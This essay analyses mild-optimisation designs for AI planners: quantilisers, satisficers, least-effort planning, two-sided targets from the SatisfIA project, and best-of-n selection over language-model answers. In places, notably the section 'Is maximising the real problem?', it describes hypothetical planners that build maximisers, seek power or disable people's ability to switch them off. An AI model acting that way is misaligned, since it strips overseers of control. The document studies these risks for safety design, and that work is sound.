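A satisficer can accept the plan "build a maximiser and let it do the job" because that plan reaches the threshold. As MIRI points out, the same plan isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. Suppose human traders would choose this plan once in a million times. A 0.01-quantiliser would then pick it at most once in 10,000 times, however high its utility, whereas a satisficer would pick it every time if it was the first plan considered.

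This protection depends on delegation being rare in the distribution. People already hand many tasks to software that optimises, and they may do so more often as the software improves. Plans drawn from a distribution copied from their behaviour would then involve delegation more often.

*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers, so a small chance of building a maximiser can add up over many decisions, as it does for a satisficer.

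### When the planner supplies its own proposals

A faster computer doesn't make a quantiliser more extreme if *q* and the proposal distribution stay the same. The quantiliser can rank more plans, but it still picks from the same top fraction. Better estimates of utility can make it more likely to pick the harmful plan, because they may show that this plan scores highest. Even then, the plan's probability can't exceed 1 in 100 in the example above.

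Better proposals can remove the protection. Suppose a strong planner generates its own candidates, and one in 20 is the plan to crash the market. If that plan ranks highest, it fills the whole top 1%, and a 0.01-quantiliser always chooses it. The bound still holds, but it is now 100 × 1/20 = 5, which excludes nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

| How often the distribution proposes the harmful plan | Highest chance at *q* = 0.1 | Highest chance at *q* = 0.01 |
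|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% | 100% |

Designers can avoid this by basing the distribution on what people do, but then the planner can't do much that people wouldn't. If people would find a working cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantiliser needs a *q* of about one in a million to find it reliably. At that setting, it can also make rare harmful plans a million times more likely.

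*Embedded Agency* describes the choice of *q* as a knob that, when turned, seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the utilities of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one in 10,000 proposals is a harmful plan that scores even higher. Reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average utility of the ordinary plans the quantiliser picks from about 0.95 to 0.995. Reducing it to 0.001 adds less than 0.005 to that average but raises the chance of picking the harmful plan from 1% to 10%. At 0.0001, the quantiliser picks the harmful plan every time.

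Setting the threshold automatically would be convenient, but the threshold could then rise as the planner becomes more capable, as it does when a planner sets its own. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a quantilising agent whose threshold people must supply, and leaves open when an agent could adjust it during use.

Another suggestion is to skip the top-ranked plans, for example by sampling from between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This would exclude the market crash in the table, which occupies only the top 0.01%. It wouldn't help if the planner proposed harmful plans all the way down to the 85th percentile, and the designers would need to know roughly at which percentile harmful plans start to appear.

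The choice of distribution also affects how likely a quantiliser is to seek power. The appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes quantilisers whose distribution gives every outcome the same probability. A distribution based on human behaviour can make power-seeking plans much rarer than they are under that uniform distribution.

### A perfect optimiser with a few bits

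One online critic considered quantilisers a failure because they perform about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits. That limit is under seven bits when *q* is 0.01 and about 20 bits when *q* is one in a million. AI safety researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and mostly found it unsatisfactory.

The comparison assumes that a plan that takes *n* bits to describe has a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. The best *n*-bit plan then makes up 1/2ⁿ of the distribution by itself, so a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2ⁿ must choose that plan or one at least as good.

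Conversely, an optimiser with slightly more than *n* bits can usually do as well as the quantiliser. A short program can generate a long list of random-looking plans, and about one in 2ⁿ of them will be in the quantiliser's top fraction. The first such plan will usually appear within a few times 2ⁿ entries, so slightly more than *n* bits are enough to specify its place in the list.

With such a distribution, almost every proposal is useless. A plan that takes 1,000 bits to describe, or about 125 characters of plain text, might need a *q* of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A quantiliser with that *q* gives hardly any protection, because it can raise the probability of a harmful plan by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

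A quantiliser behaves very differently when it draws from a distribution based on human actions. Suppose people steer a robot by remote control and manage to make coffee half the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.25 picks only from successful attempts. In the critic's terms, it is like a perfect optimiser with two bits of choice, enough to choose one of four human attempts. The robot is unlikely to do anything that a person at the controls wouldn't have done. The objection is therefore right that a quantiliser limits how selective a planner can be, but the danger of two bits of choice depends on the options available.

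### Many decisions in a row

According to MIRI, Taylor's paper acknowledges that the method depends heavily on the proposal distribution. It also acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, if ordinary trading already does a lot of damage, a guarantee of at most 100 times that damage is not very reassuring.

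Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply. Suppose people have a 10% chance of taking the harmful action at each step of a ten-step scheme. They would complete the scheme once in 10 billion tries. If the harmful action always ranks highest, a planner that applies *q* = 0.1 separately at each step completes the scheme every time, whereas one that applies *q* = 0.1 once to whole ten-step plans completes it at most once in a billion tries.

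Quantilising whole plans is much safer than quantilising each step separately, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Later mathematical work produced a reasonably fast method for planning over many steps, under an assumption about how costs in different rounds are related. More computing power could help by letting a planner choose whole plans instead of choosing step by step.

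The LessWrong forum's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But simple versions are easy to build. A developer can rank human demonstrations of a task by score and train a program to imitate only the top fraction.

### The plan that takes the least effort

Instead of choosing at random, a planner could take the acceptable plan that needs the least effort. With *e*(*x*) for the effort that plan *x* takes, the rule is:

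choose the plan with the lowest *e*(*x*) among those with *u*(*x*) ≥ *u₀*

This is stricter than a rough tendency to consider easy plans first. It guarantees that if the planner considers a plan that meets the threshold and takes three hours, it will never accept one that takes longer by the same measure. A more capable planner can only find plans that take less effort.

Everything then depends on the measure. A planner that must paint a car pink with at least a 95% chance of success might have these two options:

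| Plan | Chance of success | Own work, weaker planner | Own work, stronger planner | All the work it sets going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the car once | 0.99 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 2–3 hours |
| Build a maximiser and hand over the job | 0.9999 | 200 hours | 1 hour | Millions of hours |

If the measure of work counts only what the planner does itself, the weaker planner paints the car and the stronger one builds the maximiser. Better programming skills cut the time needed to build the maximiser from 200 hours to one, but the paint takes just as long to dry. If the measure also counts everything the plan sets in motion, both planners paint the car.

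But "everything the plan sets going" is hard to define. A painter buys lunch, the café orders more bread, and the effects spread indefinitely. To separate the plan's effects from what would have happened anyway, the planner needs a model of the world without the plan. It also has to decide how far ahead to look. If it ignores everything after a year, a plan that starts a maximiser which does nothing for the first year will seem to take almost no effort.

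The measure of effort also has to include harm, since emptying a tank by opening a valve may take less effort than pumping it out, even if the contents poison a river. A planner that minimises effort will also leave out precautions such as a mask or a dust sheet unless using one helps it meet the threshold or do better on the measure. A more capable planner will be better at finding precautions to leave out.

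Least-effort search still optimises, but it minimises effort instead of maximising utility. A flaw in the effort measure therefore causes the same problem that a flaw in the utility function causes for a maximiser, and the problem grows as the planner gets better at finding plans that only look effortless. A planner could reduce this by making low-effort plans more likely in its proposal distribution and then quantilising. A plan that exploits the measure would then be more common in the distribution than it should be, but the planner wouldn't be certain to choose it.

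*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) discusses effort-satisficing consequentialism, a moral theory in which considerations of effort determine what counts as good enough. A planner with the rule "do as well as you can in ten hours" would apply a similar idea, but its results would improve as it became more capable. With least-effort search, the standard stays fixed, and a more capable planner needs less effort to meet it.

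### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer can overshoot its threshold by any amount. In the 2017 forum post *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong prevented this with a "doubly bounded satisficer", which has an upper bound on expected utility as well as a lower one. In general, it won't turn itself into a maximiser, because a maximiser's expected utility might be above the upper bound.

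Armstrong illustrates a two-sided target with a small game. The planner will see two numbers, each drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and receive the one it picks as its utility. If the bounds on its average utility are close to ½, it can pick at random. If they are close to ⅔, the highest average possible, it has to pick the higher number almost every time. A two-sided target near the maximum therefore requires maximising, just as a threshold that high does.

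For bounds between those values, the planner could take the higher number when both are above ½ and pick at random otherwise. Armstrong gives the average as 19/48, but this seems to be a slip, because the higher number averages 5/6 when both are above ½, not 1/3. The overall average is therefore 25/48. The example still supports Armstrong's point that the planner can follow a policy that doesn't maximise any natural utility function.

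The planner can also prefer to have less information. If its bounds are close to ½ and it learns that both numbers are 0.9, it no longer has an option within bounds, even though picking at random was fine before. It would do better to commit to a policy before learning the numbers, as Sally would have in the game show.

Armstrong didn't think the design was directly useful, and pointed out a loophole. When there is no uncertainty, the planner can turn itself into a maximiser of a utility function that equals 1 if the original utility is within bounds and 0 otherwise. If that maximiser later becomes uncertain, it will behave like Bostrom's AI that has a range of acceptable paperclip totals.

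### Hitting the target on average

The SatisfIA project, led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed two-sided targets into working algorithms. It calls the targets aspirations. In the simplest version, a planner has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. If one action is worth 4, another is worth 10 and the target is 7, it chooses each with probability ½. In general, the probability of the higher action is:

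*p* = (target − lower value)/(higher value − lower value)

For a task with several steps, the planner first calculates the lowest and highest averages it could achieve from each situation. It then passes a suitable target from each step to the next. For example, a shopper has a target of five apples. Walking always gets the shopper to the market, while the bus arrives before closing time only two times in three. At the market, the shopper can buy one or two packs of three apples.

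The shopper can bring home an average of 3 to 6 apples by walking, or 2 to 4 by taking the bus. If the planner considers the bus, the closest it can get to the target of 5 with that option is 4. It can make up the difference by aiming for 6 on the walk and tossing a fair coin to choose between the two. Either way, the shopper buys two packs on reaching the market, so the average is ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 5.

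The planner's average result matches its target exactly, but the shopper comes home with either six apples or none. Much worse extremes can also average out to the target. The SatisfIA researchers warn that a planner asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature might randomise between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might be asked to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each. The acceptable combinations of expected totals form a set, and the planner has to keep its own expected totals inside it.

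At each step, the planner:

1. picks one candidate action freely, by any criterion;
2. picks further candidates that can correct the first if it would miss the target in some direction;
3. gives each candidate its own target;
4. calculates a mixture that keeps the overall average in the set and makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible;
5. draws an action from the mixture, carries it out and updates the target.

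Dima and colleagues prove that this fulfils the task whenever the planner's model of the world is correct and it starts with a set of reference policies whose results span an acceptable average. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. They don't prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but in tests on small random environments, the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

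They also published Python code, and report that preliminary experiments with a learning version look promising for tasks with one quantity. These early results show that the algorithm can run, but not that a very capable planner using it would be safe.

For a single quantity, the reference policies are the ones that minimise and maximise it. So the planner has to work out, at least approximately, what a maximiser would do, even though it doesn't have to follow that policy.

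### What more capability does to a target

A planner with a fixed target gains nothing from being able to exceed it. If the target is seven paperclips, making a million is as unacceptable as making none. This is the planner's main advantage over a satisficer with a threshold of seven, which would accept either seven or a million.

However, a more capable planner can reach the same target by mixing in more extreme actions. Suppose the planner that can choose between actions worth 4 and 10 gets a new action worth 1,000,004. It can now also reach an average of 7 by taking the new action three times in a million and the action worth 4 the rest of the time.

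An upper limit on utility can also have strange effects when utility is a probability of success. If painting a car once succeeds 99% of the time and the target range is 90% to 95%, that plan is too reliable. The planner could get into the range by skipping the job 5% of the time, which lowers the success rate to about 94%. Most owners would prefer 99%, but extending the range to 100% would make the planner a satisficer again.

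An upper bound on utility doesn't limit side effects either. Taking over a factory to make exactly seven paperclips meets the target just as well as making them by hand does. Once the planner's *expected* total is acceptable, the rule doesn't reward it for making the total more certain. But the rule doesn't forbid this, and a designer who asked for the smallest possible variance would bring back the incentive to do it.

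Dima and colleagues therefore use the planner's freedom in choosing actions to add safety criteria. One is the planner's potential for disorder, or how unpredictable it could make the future if it tried to or malfunctioned. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people. They advise having the planner choose at random, with safer actions more likely, because minimising these scores outright would be another form of extreme optimisation.

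Simple criteria meant to keep a planner moderate can lead it to extreme actions. In an example from the SatisfIA project, a planner has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. One criterion, meant to keep the number of apples still needed away from the extremes of what it could still collect, made the planner harvest the maximum on each of the first two days. Another, meant to keep each day's harvest moderate, made it do nothing for four days and then harvest two, six and six. Neither criterion took enough of the future into account to prevent this.

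Satisficing is a special case of the algorithm, in which the top of the target range is the highest achievable average. Because the range can shrink during the task, a planner that starts as a satisficer may later have an upper bound below the maximum. It would then avoid maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

### Is maximising the real problem?

A commenter on the SatisfIA project argued that the danger comes from conflicting goals, not from maximising. An AI whose goal is only a few trillion paperclips may still predict that people will shut it down, and the surest way to get the paperclips may be to remove people's ability to interfere. The commenter considered quantilisers a dead end for much the same reason.

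A project author agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and said that targets might be necessary for safety but weren't a complete solution. The author thought an AI should refuse a request for a trillion paperclips because making them would probably interfere with other people's goals, and that some kind of human jury might have to approve each plan from the most powerful systems.

The commenter's argument is strongest when the target is close to the most the planner can achieve. Suppose the target is seven paperclips on average and there is a 10% chance that people will switch the planner off before it makes any. The planner can compensate by aiming for about 7.8 whenever it is left running, since 0.9 × 7.8 is about 7. If it can make at most 7.5, it can't compensate and has to reduce the chance of being switched off. A planner that can make 1,000 can easily compensate, so extra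 capability makes it less necessary to resist people when the target is modest and fixed. A target of several trillion would leave much less room to compensate.

The commenter also raised Turner's argument that satisficers and quantilisers tend to seek power. The author replied that the argument seems to assume a random choice among plans, whereas the project uses explicit safety criteria. Turner's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the planner, but the planner then needs an accurate measure of power. The author mentioned several candidate measures and said the main difficulty is calculating them in complex environments.

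The author also objected that picking at random among acceptable plans may take too much computation in tasks with many steps, and that unsafe plans may not be rare enough for a random choice to avoid them.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

Some of these designs are easy to try with language models, which already draw their answers from a probability distribution. A developer can generate 1,000 answers, score them with another program, and return one of the top 100 at random. This procedure approximates a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1.

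Returning the best of *n* answers gives a similar guarantee, since an answer's chance of being returned is at most *n* times its original probability. With 100 answers, a top-scoring harmful answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries has just under a 1% chance of being returned. If faster hardware leads the developer to generate 10,000 answers, that chance rises to 63%. With a quantiliser, generating more answers only makes the estimate of the top 10% more accurate.

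Training with a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour can also limit how much more likely any answer becomes. In the ideal case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength *β*, no answer becomes more than *e*^(1/*β*) times as likely as before. If *β* is 0.2, that is about 148 times. The limit disappears if rewards have no maximum, and it holds whether or not the original model was safe.

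*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, a method that satisfices on only some objectives. As the model produces its answer, SITAlign maximises one objective and keeps the others above set thresholds. It was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with helpfulness as the main objective and a threshold for harmlessness. SITAlign beat the leading method for balancing several objectives by a margin of 22.3% in the share of comparisons it won or tied on helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, and it still met the harmlessness threshold.

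This is a useful result for people who want helpful answers, but it isn't a test of whether a planner stays at good enough. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness. Suppose it has to choose among four answers, with a harmlessness threshold of 0.7:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The rule selects C, which barely meets the harmlessness threshold. If helpful answers tend to be riskier, a larger search will often select an answer close to that threshold. It will also find more answers that pass only because the harmlessness score is wrong.

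A developer could swap the two objectives, requiring a helpfulness of at least 0.75 and then choosing the most harmless answer. That rule selects B. More computing power would then go into making the answer safer instead of more helpful, as long as the harmlessness score could be trusted.
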